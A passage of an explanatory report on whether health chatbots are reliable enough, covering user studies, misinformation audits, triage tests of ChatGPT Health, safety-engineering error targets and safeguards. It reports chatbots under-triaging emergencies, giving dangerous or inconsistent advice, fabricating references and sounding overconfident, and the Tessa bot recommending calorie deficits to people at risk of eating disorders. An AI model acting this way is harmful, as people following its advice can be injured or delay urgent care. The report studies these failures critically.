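Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's opening message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those users supplied more later. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were correct. The conditions people listed afterwards were correct 39 per cent of the time, so people were scarcely better than chance at picking the good suggestions. A layperson has little basis for choosing when right and wrong suggestions look equally plausible.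 One participant relied on the fact that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The models were also inconsistent. Two people sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care.

Tests without human participants failed to predict these problems. The models usually scored above the pass mark on medical exam questions about the same conditions. Language models playing patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, much more often than the human participants did. The simulated patients' scores also varied much less than people's, and their scores on naming conditions were unrelated to people's scores on the same scenarios.

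The experiment took place between August and October 2024, so its models are now more than two years old. The participants were also pretending to be ill, and someone with a real headache might volunteer more information or take the advice more seriously. The age of the models probably matters more for how they converse than for their medical knowledge. GPT-4o and the others could nearly always identify the relevant condition, so more medical knowledge would not fix the problems in conversation. To fix those, a newer model would have to ask for the missing symptoms and make the most important advice hard to overlook. The Oxford results don't show how much better current models are at either.

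### Questions that attract misinformation

Many people without symptoms ask chatbots about vaccines, diets and supplements. Nicholas Tiller and six colleagues audited chatbots' answers to such questions in a 2026 *BMJ Open* paper. In February 2025 they asked each of five chatbots 50 questions, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that 30 per cent of the answers were somewhat problematic and 20 per cent highly problematic. An answer was problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment or to harm.

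Open-ended questions, such as requests for a list of the best supplements, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. The chatbots did much better on questions with a fixed set of responses and on questions about vaccines and cancer, where the scientific consensus is clear and widely published. They nearly always sounded certain, and they refused only two of the 250 questions. None of them gave a fully accurate list of references.

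A fifth is a high rate, but it was not measured on ordinary health questions. The researchers worded the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation and acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem. Some questions also have little to do with medical harm. *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) lists one about whether women will ever beat men in an elite marathon. According to Hedrih, the study tested ChatGPT 3.5, which dates from 2022, and 2024 models of the other chatbots, including Grok 2 and Gemini 2.0.

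One widely repeated figure from the audit is doubtful. BMJ Group says 58 per cent of Grok's answers were highly problematic, but ScienceAlert says 58 per cent were problematic to any degree. ScienceAlert's version fits better with its figures of 52 per cent for ChatGPT and 50 per cent for Meta AI, and with the finding that the five chatbots did not differ significantly in overall quality.

Ordinary questions from patients seem to produce fewer dangerous answers. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) cites a study by Draelos and co-authors in which physicians found 5 to 13 per cent of answers to 222 patient questions unsafe. Claude had the lowest rate, and GPT-4o and Llama had the highest. These models are also out of date.

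Tests of newer chatbots have covered narrower subjects. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* examined 44 answers about a wrist injury, 11 each from ChatGPT 5.5, Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Eight answers, all from Copilot and Gemini, contained something inaccurate or misleading, but none met the study's definition of potentially harmful advice. That is encouraging, but 11 answers per chatbot about one injury can't rule out a fairly high error rate on other health questions.

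References have improved less. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, between 18 and 50 per cent of ChatGPT-5.2's references on rosacea, a common skin condition, were fabricated. Claude gave no specific references for 70 per cent of the questions, which avoids fabrication but gives readers fewer sources for checking the answers.

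### Recognising an emergency

The most serious mistake a health chatbot could make is probably to tell someone to wait when they need an ambulance. This is an example of under-triage, which means judging a case less urgent than it is. In January 2026, days after OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested how well it judged urgency. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that it under-triaged 52 per cent of emergencies.

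The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history, and one that also had measurements such as blood test results. They made 16 variants of each version by changing the patient's race and sex, whether the message included a comment that might sway the judgment, and whether the patient had trouble getting to care. This produced 960 answers. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters, from A for staying at home to D for going to the emergency department. They instructed it to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first.

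The 52 per cent comes from 33 of 64 answers, all about just two patients. One is a 36-year-old with asthma who is still wheezing after 12 hours and four uses of an inhaler. The other is a 23-year-old with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma patient in 28 of 32 answers and the diabetic patient in 5 of 32. In those 33 answers, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

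The researchers later added four textbook emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers. Including these answers lowers the under-triage rate from 52 to 17 per cent. Headlines such as Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* therefore overstate the failure rate, although the same article quotes Ramaswamy saying the tool performed well in textbook cases.

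ChatGPT Health also often recommended more care than people needed. When the right answer was to stay at home, it recommended seeing a doctor 65 per cent of the time, and 95 per cent of the time when the message contained no measurements. Such advice is safer for the individual but could fill clinics with people who don't need a doctor.

More worryingly, ChatGPT Health was inconsistent in displaying a banner that directs people to crisis support. For a patient with suicidal thoughts and a specific method in mind, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained no blood test results, and in none of the 16 when it included them. Adding these results should not remove a crisis warning. Across seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in 41 of 224 answers. However, the banner is only part of the response, and in psychiatric cases with a single correct urgency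 level, the tool rated the urgency too low in only 1 of 64 answers.

The published referee reports contain most of the objections that critics later raised. One referee pointed out that the emergency result was based on only two conditions, and that the 960 answers were not 960 separate tests, because changing the patient's race or sex made little difference. Another doubted that the public would write messages as tidy as the researchers' scenarios, or consult a chatbot in a true emergency. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that the study was a stress test, and that messier messages would probably worsen performance. According to iatroX's *ChatGPT Health Under-Triaged 52% of Emergencies*, OpenAI objected that people typically use the tool in longer conversations, with follow-up questions.

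In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested those objections on six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used the original scenarios without the variations in race, sex and circumstances. They also had a language model rewrite each scenario in a patient's words, and a physician checked that the facts were unchanged. The table gives the under-triage rate on the asthma and ketoacidosis cases.

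| Wording of the message | Answer as a single letter | Answer in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17% | 35% |
| Patient's own style | 21% | 50% |

The rate tripled from the original format to a more natural conversation, though the medical facts stayed the same. However, every free-text answer that counted as under-triage recommended care within 24 to 48 hours. Many were conditional. A typical reply about ketoacidosis told the patient to check their glucose and ketones at once, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. Two language models classified each answer by its main recommendation, and they usually classified this one as "within 24 to 48 hours".

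In an earlier experiment with a different asthma scenario, the format had the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in 25 of 25 free-text answers and in none of 25 when it had to answer by picking a letter. So neither format consistently makes the models look safer.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the 52 per cent figure reflects how the models were tested as much as how they performed. They argue that conditional advice is a reasonable first step in a conversation, and the physician who checked a sample rated 20 of 23 answers as safe. That physician also disagreed with Mount Sinai's label of the asthma case as a definite emergency. However, they did not test ChatGPT Health itself, and only one physician checked the answers. Conditional advice also requires a frightened person to take a reading, interpret it and change plans accordingly. The Oxford study gives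 a reason to worry about this, because many participants did not include even one relevant condition from the conversation in their answer.

Some of the original criticism still holds after the retest. When the asthma patient's message included measurements, such as low oxygen and raised carbon dioxide, ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 13 of 16 answers. In the same format, the six newer models recommended the emergency department every time. According to the Mount Sinai team's log, ChatGPT Health was running on a small model, GPT-5-mini, which may explain the difference. How capable the best available model is, therefore, is a poor guide to how safe a particular product is.

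### Better results in tests and clinics

OpenAI's own test, HealthBench, gives a more favourable picture of progress. The test, which Arora and colleagues published in 2025, scores replies to 5,000 realistic health conversations against criteria written by 262 physicians. A reply might gain points for recommending emergency care or asking about a missing symptom, and lose them for a dangerous suggestion. GPT-4o, by most measures the strongest model in the Oxford study, scored 32 per cent, while OpenAI's o3, released less than a year later, scored 60 per cent.

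A reply can lose points for incomplete or poorly explained advice, so a score of 60 per cent does not mean that 40 per cent of the answers were unsafe. A reply can also earn most of its points and still contain a serious error, so a high score does not guarantee safety. In addition, a language model grades the replies, and OpenAI created the test and develops the models that scored best. Even so, HealthBench uses conversations instead of exam questions and gives credit for seeking information, so it measures what people need from a chatbot more closely than most automatic tests do.

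The strongest favourable evidence comes from a study of 39,849 real patient visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi (Korom et al., 2025). The clinics were run by Penda Health, a primary care provider that worked with OpenAI on the project. Some clinicians had a tool based on GPT-4o that checked their notes during the visit and alerted them to possible mistakes. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it.

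This shows that a model that often fails laypeople can still make care safer. The clinician examined the patient, wrote the notes and decided whether to act on a warning, so the model did not depend on a patient's account of what mattered. Correct warnings could stop a mistake, and false alarms usually took up only a little time. However, the reviewers judged errors in the records, so the results do not establish how many patients avoided an injury. They also provide little evidence about chatbots that patients use alone.

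### Injuries outside the laboratory

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who arrived at a US hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Worried about the effects of table salt (sodium chloride), he had set out to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he had spent three months using sodium bromide, bought online, instead. Bromide builds up in the body and can cause psychosis. He became paranoid and saw and heard things that were not there. He tried to leave, and doctors held him involuntarily for psychiatric care. He recovered after about three weeks in hospital.

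The poisoning is well documented, but the chatbot's part in it is uncertain because the doctors never saw the conversation. They could only infer from the dates that the man had probably used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4. He recalled reading that bromide could replace chloride, which is true for some purposes, such as cleaning. When the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that the context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account plausible, but it doesn't show what he typed or read.

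If his conversation resembled the doctors' test, the AI failed mainly because it neither asked the man about his purpose nor warned him not to eat the substance.

No systematic count of injuries from chatbot health advice appears to exist. ECRI, an independent patient safety organisation, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard of 2026, according to iatroX, but that ranking is a judgment about priorities, not a count of injuries. Case reports can't provide a count either, because a doctor has to learn that the patient used a chatbot, suspect a connection and choose to publish. Doctors also don't write case reports about patients whom a chatbot correctly sent to hospital.

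To attribute an injury to a chatbot, an investigator would need a record of the conversation, evidence that the user acted on it, and some idea of what the user would have done otherwise. The alternative matters because it is often a web search, a relative's opinion or doing nothing, all of which also lead to injuries.

The number of injuries cannot be calculated from the test results either. OpenAI says more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each day, according to Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026). If the answers seriously harmed one in a million of them, about 40 people would be injured a day, and at one in 100 million, about one person would be injured every two and a half days. The published evidence does not show which rate is closer to the truth, or how many injuries the answers prevent.

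## How low must the error rate be where safety is at stake, and can safeguards reach it?

Safety engineers judge a possible failure by how much harm it would do and how often it is likely to happen. The greater the harm, the rarer the failure must be. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) applies this principle to large aircraft. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, a guidance circular, gives rough limits per hour of flight:

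| Type of failure | Effect on people | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some physical discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

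According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the last figure comes from an overall aim of less than one accident from system failures in 10 million flight hours. If a typical large aircraft has 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each one is allowed a hundredth of that rate.

Other industries use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. It has four safety integrity levels. A system that acts only occasionally must fail on fewer than 1 in 10 demands at level 1 and fewer than 1 in 10,000 at level 4. A system in frequent or continuous use must average less than one failure per 100,000 hours at level 1 and less than one per 100 million hours at level 4. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) puts the boundary between the two kinds of use at one demand a year.

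### Why these limits don't fit a chatbot

More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, by OpenAI's count. If each person asks one question a day, ChatGPT receives about 1.7 million health questions an hour. The per-demand limit for level 1 would allow almost 4 million dangerous failures a day, while the hourly limit for the same level would allow the whole service about one failure in 170 billion questions. Neither is a sensible target, and the standard gives no way to choose between them for a service like this.

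A shutdown valve also acts directly on the plant, whereas bad advice does harm only if someone follows it. Suppose a health service accepts one serious injury per 10 million answers, and one wrong answer in 100 leads to such an injury. It can then tolerate one wrong answer in 100,000. If people trust the chatbot more, so that one wrong answer in ten leads to such an injury, the limit drops to one in a million. The acceptable injury rate is a moral choice, and the share of wrong answers that lead to injury is very hard to measure, for the same reasons that injuries from chatbot advice are hard to count.

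The FAA also distinguishes a failure, in which a part stops working as intended, from an error, such as a mistake in the design. It applies its probabilities only to hazards that are "statistically controllable". A model that invents a dosage is doing what its training led it to do, so it has not failed in this sense. For mistakes in complex designs, the FAA relies on a disciplined process of finding and correcting them. It also does not accept a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience shows that the failure can happen.

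The FAA's treatment of emergency exits and cabin lighting may be a closer precedent for a chatbot. Evacuations differ so much that nobody can calculate the probability of a given failure, so the FAA exempts this equipment from the probability limits and requires specific design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a chatbot answers n test questions without a dangerous error. If its true failure rate is p and the questions are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can rule out any failure rate for which that chance is below 5 per cent. The boundary is where:

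(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the upper 95 per cent confidence limit for the failure rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications in more than 30 patients.

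At 95 per cent confidence, a test of 100 cases with no failures rules out only failure rates above 3 per cent. A chatbot that dangerously misleads one person in 40 would still pass such a test about 8 per cent of the time. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 cases with no failures, or 460,000 for 99 per cent confidence. If one case fails, the number needed for 95 per cent confidence rises to roughly 470,000.

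Some of the encouraging results in the previous section look weaker by this measure. Eleven harmless answers about a wrist injury rule out only harm rates above about 24 per cent for that chatbot. ChatGPT Health's 128 correct answers about textbook emergencies concerned only four patients, in 32 variants each, and the variants hardly changed the answers. Counted as four independent cases, they rule out only error rates above 53 per cent, compared with 2.3 per cent if all 128 were independent.

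In the classic warning about such testing, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A tester would have to run one copy for more than a million years, on average, to see a failure, and running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, likewise held that nobody could demonstrate such reliability in software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, even IEC 61508 recognises that demonstrating it by statistical testing is very difficult.

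Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. If their computer received only one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would be 1.3 years. Chatbot testing can be sped up in a similar way, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once and collect 300,000 answers quickly.

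Judging the answers takes the most time. A physician who spent five minutes on each of 300,000 answers would need 25,000 hours, or more than 12 working years. Having three physicians judge each answer would triple the hours. A large developer could pay for this, so a target of 1 in 100,000 isn't hopeless. A target of 1 in 10 million would take a hundred times as much work.

Automatic grading is cheaper, but Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) point out in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* that the mathematics holds only if every failure is detected. If a grading program catches only half of the dangerous answers, 300,000 cases in which it finds none show a rate below 1 in 50,000, not 1 in 100,000. If it can't detect one kind of error, no number of cases will reveal it. Physicians don't detect every failure either, as their disagreement about the urgency of the asthma case showed.

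### Why chatbots are harder to test than most software

The 3/n rule also assumes that the test questions represent the ones people will ask. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two distributions must be identical, because even a small difference can hide a disastrous failure. They give the example of software with a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. If one unusual combination of inputs switches that mode on, years of flawless operation without that combination would not reveal the danger. In another case, a developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on GPS signals, but the software soon stopped working properly after the assessors turned on a GPS jammer.

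Engineers can often list the inputs a valve controller will receive, but a chatbot's users can type anything, and their questions change with each new drug or diet. Some unexpected inputs, such as the blood test results that made ChatGPT Health's crisis banner disappear, resemble the hidden maintenance mode.

A model's answer to the same question can also vary between runs. The rule still works for these random failures, as long as the tester also draws the questions at random. But one correct answer doesn't show that the model will reliably answer that question correctly. To show that the model fails each of 1,000 important questions less than 1 per cent of the time, a tester would need 300 runs of each without an error, or 300,000 in all.

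Updates cause a deeper problem. The evidence from a clean run applies only to the version tested, and developers replace models every few months and edit system prompts in between. Counting earlier versions' results towards a new one assumes that fixing errors makes a system steadily better. Butler and Finelli examined that assumption using a program whose failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to 0.08 per cent over six stages of bug fixing. Even if the trend continued perfectly, testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last bug that had to be fixed. Retraining a model is less precise than fixing a bug, since it can make unrelated answers worse.

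Finally, many people use the same model. A doctor who is wrong about aspirin can harm only their own patients, while the same mistake in a popular chatbot reaches everyone who asks. The FAA treats failures as a single failure unless someone can show that they are independent, and it does not normally allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe. However, once somebody notices a shared mistake, the developer can correct it for everyone at once.

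### Looking up the answer

In NOHARM, the best system gave advice that could cause severe harm in 2.9 per cent of cases. To reduce that rate to 1 in 100,000, safeguards would have to remove all but one in 2,900 of those errors. This is a rough guide to what safeguards must achieve, and a harsh one, because the cases were difficult and potential harm doesn't always lead to injury.

The best system used retrieval, as did the other three clinical tools, which also had very low error rates. Retrieval replaces the model's imperfect recall with text that an editor has checked and can update. Users can also check the answer against that text.

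It is less clear how much of the tools' advantage comes from retrieval, because Wu and colleagues compared finished products, not the same model with and without its library. They suspect that the tools also have carefully written system prompts, which would explain why the tools did worse when given extra instructions to be complete. The result is good evidence for buying such a tool, but weaker evidence that adding search would improve an ordinary chatbot.

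Retrieval can fail if the search misses the right page, the page is out of date, or the model adds something the page doesn't support, especially in a language with little training text. If the search finds a suitable page 95 per cent of the time and the model uses it faithfully 98 per cent of the time, both steps succeed in about 93 per cent of cases. When the evidence itself has a gap, as with coated aspirin, the model must still detect that gap, even if the search is perfect.

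### Checking by a second model

Measurements are more mixed than the National Academy of Medicine suggests when it calls comparing the outputs of two models a reliable way to reduce hallucinations. Wu and colleagues tested three arrangements of three leading general models on the NOHARM cases: a model revised its own answer, a second model revised the first one's answer, or one model combined several independent answers.

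The gains from these teams depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer, and a badly ordered team could do worse than its best member alone. Teams that mixed models from different companies did better than models reviewing their own work. Wu and colleagues infer that models from different companies make partly different mistakes, so one can catch what another misses.

If the first model makes a dangerous error in 3 per cent of cases and the reviewer misses a fifth of those errors, the rate falls to 0.6 per cent. But if both models learned from the same misleading pages, the reviewer might miss four fifths of the errors, and the rate would fall only to 2.4 per cent. To reach a rate of 1 in 100,000, the reviewer would have to catch 99.97 per cent of the first model's dangerous errors.

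Engineers faced the same problem long ago when they had separate teams write versions of a program and let the versions vote. Butler and Finelli found no sound basis for assuming that the versions would fail independently, and experiments suggested that they didn't. Language models share some errors. In the study of invented software packages, all five models produced the same 104 false names.

A different kind of checker should share fewer of the model's errors. The knowledge graph that Alber and colleagues used caught most of the harmful content in their test, and looking up a package name in the official registry shows whether it exists. Such checks work only for claims recorded in a database, and they don't detect omissions, which made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM.

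### Abstaining below a threshold

A system can also withhold answers that are too uncertain. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, silence earns 0 and an error loses 99. By the threshold rule of Kalai and colleagues, the system should answer only if its chance of being right is above 99/(1 + 99), or 99 per cent. At 98 per cent, answering loses one point on average.

Even a model that follows this rule perfectly can be wrong on one in 100 of its least certain answers. Lowering that to one in 100,000 would take a penalty of 99,999 points and a model whose confidence is still reliable at that level. Current evidence is discouraging, since the models that Kalai and colleagues tested guessed too often even at a nine-point penalty. Making a model compare two of its own answers removes many errors, but it discards some right answers and misses any error that the model repeats.

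The rule also treats silence as harmless, which is false in an emergency. Suppose someone describes a sudden, terrible headache, and the reply "I can't help with that" carries an expected penalty of 50 points because the person may go to bed instead of seeking help. If silence loses S points and an error loses L, the threshold for answering becomes (L − S)/(1 + L). With L at 99 and S at 50, it drops from 99 to 49 per cent, so a refusal that looks cautious can be riskier than an answer.

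In practice the chatbot can also refer the person to someone who can examine them, which does little harm if the headache turns out to be harmless. Abstaining makes most sense when the chatbot refers the person with an urgency that matches the symptoms, so it may need to estimate how urgent a problem is even when it can't identify the problem.

### Fixed answers for dangerous topics

For a few subjects, a developer can replace the model's answer with text that experts wrote in advance. A detector looks for messages about subjects such as suicide, overdose or chest pain, and the system responds with the prepared text. The model doesn't generate this text, so it can't introduce an invented dose. The FDA's consumer page on ibuprofen and aspirin would make a good fixed answer because it is short and refers people to a doctor for the timing of doses.

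The detector can still miss a message, which leaves the user unprotected. Even a well-written warning is no help if it doesn't appear, as with ChatGPT Health's inconsistent crisis banner.

A more sensitive detector raises more false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 messages describe real emergencies. A detector that catches 95 per cent of emergencies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other messages will show a warning to 95 people who need it and 999 who don't. Users who see about ten needless warnings for every real one may learn to ignore them.

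Fixed answers also cover only the dangers that somebody foresaw. The man who poisoned himself with sodium bromide was apparently asking how to cut down on chloride, which few people would have listed as a dangerous topic. Fixed answers become outdated, too. One written about daily aspirin in 2016 would have needed rewriting in 2022.

### Human review

In many clinics, the last safeguard is a professional who reads the model's draft before it reaches the patient. The professional may have information the model lacks, such as how ill the patient looks, and bears responsibility for the decision.

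The weakness of this arrangement is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Wu and colleagues, citing earlier research, warn that the risk can grow as a system improves. A doctor who has read hundreds of good drafts has reason to trust the next one, and an incomplete answer looks just like a complete one. If a doctor reviews 50 drafts a day and one in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, the doctor will encounter one about every 20 working days. Approving every draft would be right nearly every time, and time pressure also encourages doctors to do so.

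The physicians in Wu and colleagues' own trial often left out good advice from the AI, which is a different weakness. This doesn't contradict the warning, because people who are too slow to accept good suggestions can also be too slow to reject bad ones. But the trial measured how much the physicians' plans improved, not how often they let a planted error through, so it can't show how large automation bias is among doctors using current models.

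A clinic could measure its reviewers' miss rate by adding drafts with known errors to the queue and removing them before they reach a patient. If reviewers caught all of 100 such errors, the 3/n rule would put their miss rate below 3 per cent, at least for similar errors. Reviewers who know about the test would probably also stay more alert.

The order of work may also matter. In the Nairobi clinics, the clinician wrote the notes and the model looked for mistakes, so the clinician had to think about the patient before seeing any machine advice. Clinicians with the tool made fewer errors. Wu and colleagues expect many health systems to do the reverse and have clinicians audit samples of AI output, because nobody has time to read it all. People who use a chatbot at home have no one to review its answers.

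### Several safeguards together

The FAA considers a single safety technique rarely adequate and usually expects at least two. Combining safeguards can greatly reduce the error rate. If a model makes dangerous errors in 3 per cent of cases and three independent safeguards each catch 90 per cent of the errors that reach them, the final rate is 3 in 100,000. A fourth independent safeguard, equally effective, would lower it to 3 in a million.

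That calculation depends almost entirely on the safeguards being independent. Suppose one error in ten comes from an outdated guideline that the search tool retrieves, the second model learned in training and the reviewing doctor remembers from medical school. None of the safeguards will catch these errors, so the final rate can't fall below 0.3 per cent, however many more safeguards of the same kind the developer adds. Aircraft engineers have to look for such common causes before they multiply probabilities. A chatbot developer could do the same by tracing the errors that get past every safeguard.

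A low error rate is easier to achieve on a narrower task. A tool that only checks pairs of common medicines against a maintained database has a limited set of inputs, so testers can cover much of that set, and the tool can refuse everything else. Open-ended health advice from a general chatbot is much further from a rate of one dangerous error in 100,000, and no test described here demonstrates that rate.

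### Compared with what?

Many people would object that this standard is unreasonable, because a patient's alternative to a chatbot may be a long wait, a web search, a tired clinician or no advice at all, rather than a perfect doctor. Wu and colleagues make this argument with their "do nothing" comparison, which did worse than every AI system they tested. A regulator that demanded near-perfection could keep people from something much better than what they have.

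The objection is serious, but its strength depends on what users would have done without the chatbot. Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk of serious harm from a certain symptom is 2 per cent for people who see a clinician, 5 per cent for those who follow a chatbot and 20 per cent for those who do nothing. Of 1,000 chatbot users, 50 come to harm. If 300 of them would otherwise have seen a clinician and 700 would have done nothing, 146 would have come to harm without the chatbot. If 900 would have seen a clinician and 100 would have done nothing, the number would have been 38. In this example, the chatbot does more harm than good if more than 83 per cent of its users would otherwise have seen a clinician.

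In the first group, the chatbot prevents 96 injuries overall, but the 300 people who gave up a clinic visit suffer 15 injuries instead of 6. A sensible developer would therefore try to make the chatbot add to care without replacing it, by having it refer people to a clinician when they need one and can see one.

The argument also needs evidence from people using the tool. Models given a full written case do much better than doing nothing, but the Oxford participants who had a chatbot made no better choices about what to do than those who relied mostly on web searches and their own knowledge. For those 2024 chatbots and users, that comparison gave no reason to accept the errors. The Nairobi study supports the argument best because it compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who didn't, as both treated real patients.

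It is harder to tell whether AI is safer than clinicians, who also make mistakes. In NOHARM, many AI systems outscored the physicians, but the scoring rewarded complete written answers, and a clinician can also examine the patient and follow up. A fair comparison would measure what happened to patients and count severe errors separately, since a chatbot could make fewer mistakes overall and still tell more people with a brain haemorrhage to lie down in a dark room.

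Even where a chatbot is safer than no advice, that doesn't excuse errors that are easy to prevent, such as a crisis banner that disappears when a user mentions a blood test.

A large practical advantage of the comparative standard is that ordinary studies can test it. If the alternative leads to serious harm in 5 per cent of cases, a trial with several hundred people in each group could detect a large improvement, whereas confirming a rate no higher than 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 cases without serious harm. But the smaller trial can't reliably detect rare disasters. If none occurred among 1,000 users, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, which would mean up to 120,000 disasters a day in a service with 40 million daily users. The developer would have to keep looking for such disasters after release.

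## Has unreliability kept these tools from the public?

Unreliability has not kept general chatbots from the public. OpenAI says more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, even though nobody has shown that its dangerous errors are as rare as safety engineers would demand.

Unreliability has had more effect on products built for medical use. Companies have held some of these back, withdrawn others and released a few within tight limits, while people ask general chatbots the same questions. Inaccuracy only partly explains the companies' decisions, and legal liability, privacy and the cost of approval sometimes mattered more.

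### Use without approval

OpenAI's figure comes from its own analysis, and "health and wellness" includes recipes and exercise plans as well as chest pain, so not all the questions it counts are safety-critical. Independent figures are lower. KFF, a US health policy organisation, found in a 2024 poll that about one in six American adults used chatbots for health information at least once a month. That share has probably risen since. Even among people who used AI, 56 per cent were not confident that its health information was accurate.

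OpenAI unveiled ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, according to *OpenAI's GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide* (McCarty, 2026). It lets users connect their medical records and fitness apps, so an answer can draw on a recent blood test. Anthropic announced similar features for Claude within days. Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital* reports that both companies' terms disclaim liability for the accuracy of health answers. Futurism quotes OpenAI's description of its product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Such disclaimers leave users to bear the consequences of a mistake without making the answers more accurate. The Mount Sinai triage test, run the same month, gave some idea of what those mistakes could be.

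At launch, OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT Health in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. European privacy law is a more likely reason than concern about accuracy. The main new feature was access to medical records, and people in those places could still ask ordinary ChatGPT the same questions.

Google launched no comparable product that month. In *ChatGPT’s AI Health-Care Push Has a Fatal Flaw*, Olson (2026) suggests that Google may have learned from experience how badly such efforts can go. This is a columnist's inference, and Google was already putting AI-written answers above the results of many health searches.

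### Tools that companies withdrew

The clearest case of a tool being withdrawn over bad advice is Tessa, a chatbot from the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA). In 2023 NEDA decided to close its telephone helpline but planned to keep Tessa and other resources. Researchers had written the replies for Tessa's original version in advance. In a trial with about 700 women at risk of an eating disorder, that version reduced their concern about weight and shape.

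Then Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, tried Tessa and published the results. It had suggested eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned, weighing herself every week and measuring her body fat with calipers. This advice is dangerous for someone with an eating disorder, though a dietitian might say much the same to some patients. NEDA took Tessa offline at the end of May. Cass, which operated Tessa, had added a generative feature, and NEDA said nobody had told it about the change.

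The human helpline, however, closed for reasons other than inaccuracy. NEDA's managers cited growing numbers of callers in crisis, long waits and the legal liability of having volunteers handle such calls. The helpline's staff had recently voted to form a union and regarded the closure as retaliation. People who had relied on NEDA for a conversation now had neither the helpline nor the chatbot.

Woebot, a therapy app that about 1.5 million people had used, closed in June 2025 for a different reason. It relied mostly on replies that people had written in advance, so it was far more predictable than ChatGPT. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the news site STAT that it closed largely because of the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. She also complained that the agency had not worked out how to handle language models. After Woebot closed, people could still talk about depression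 with general chatbots, whose makers, unlike Woebot's, had never sought FDA approval.

More often, a company removes the offending output and keeps the tool. In January 2026 the *Guardian* reported that Google's AI summaries gave misleading health information. Searches for the normal range of liver blood tests produced lists of numbers with little context and no allowance for age or sex, so a person with serious liver disease might have concluded that nothing was wrong. Google removed the summaries for two such searches, but the newspaper found that slightly different wordings still produced summaries. Google also kept summaries about cancer and mental health that the newspaper had criticised. It said that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and that the information in many of them was not inaccurate. That may well be true of the liver numbers, which were misleading mainly because they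 lacked context.

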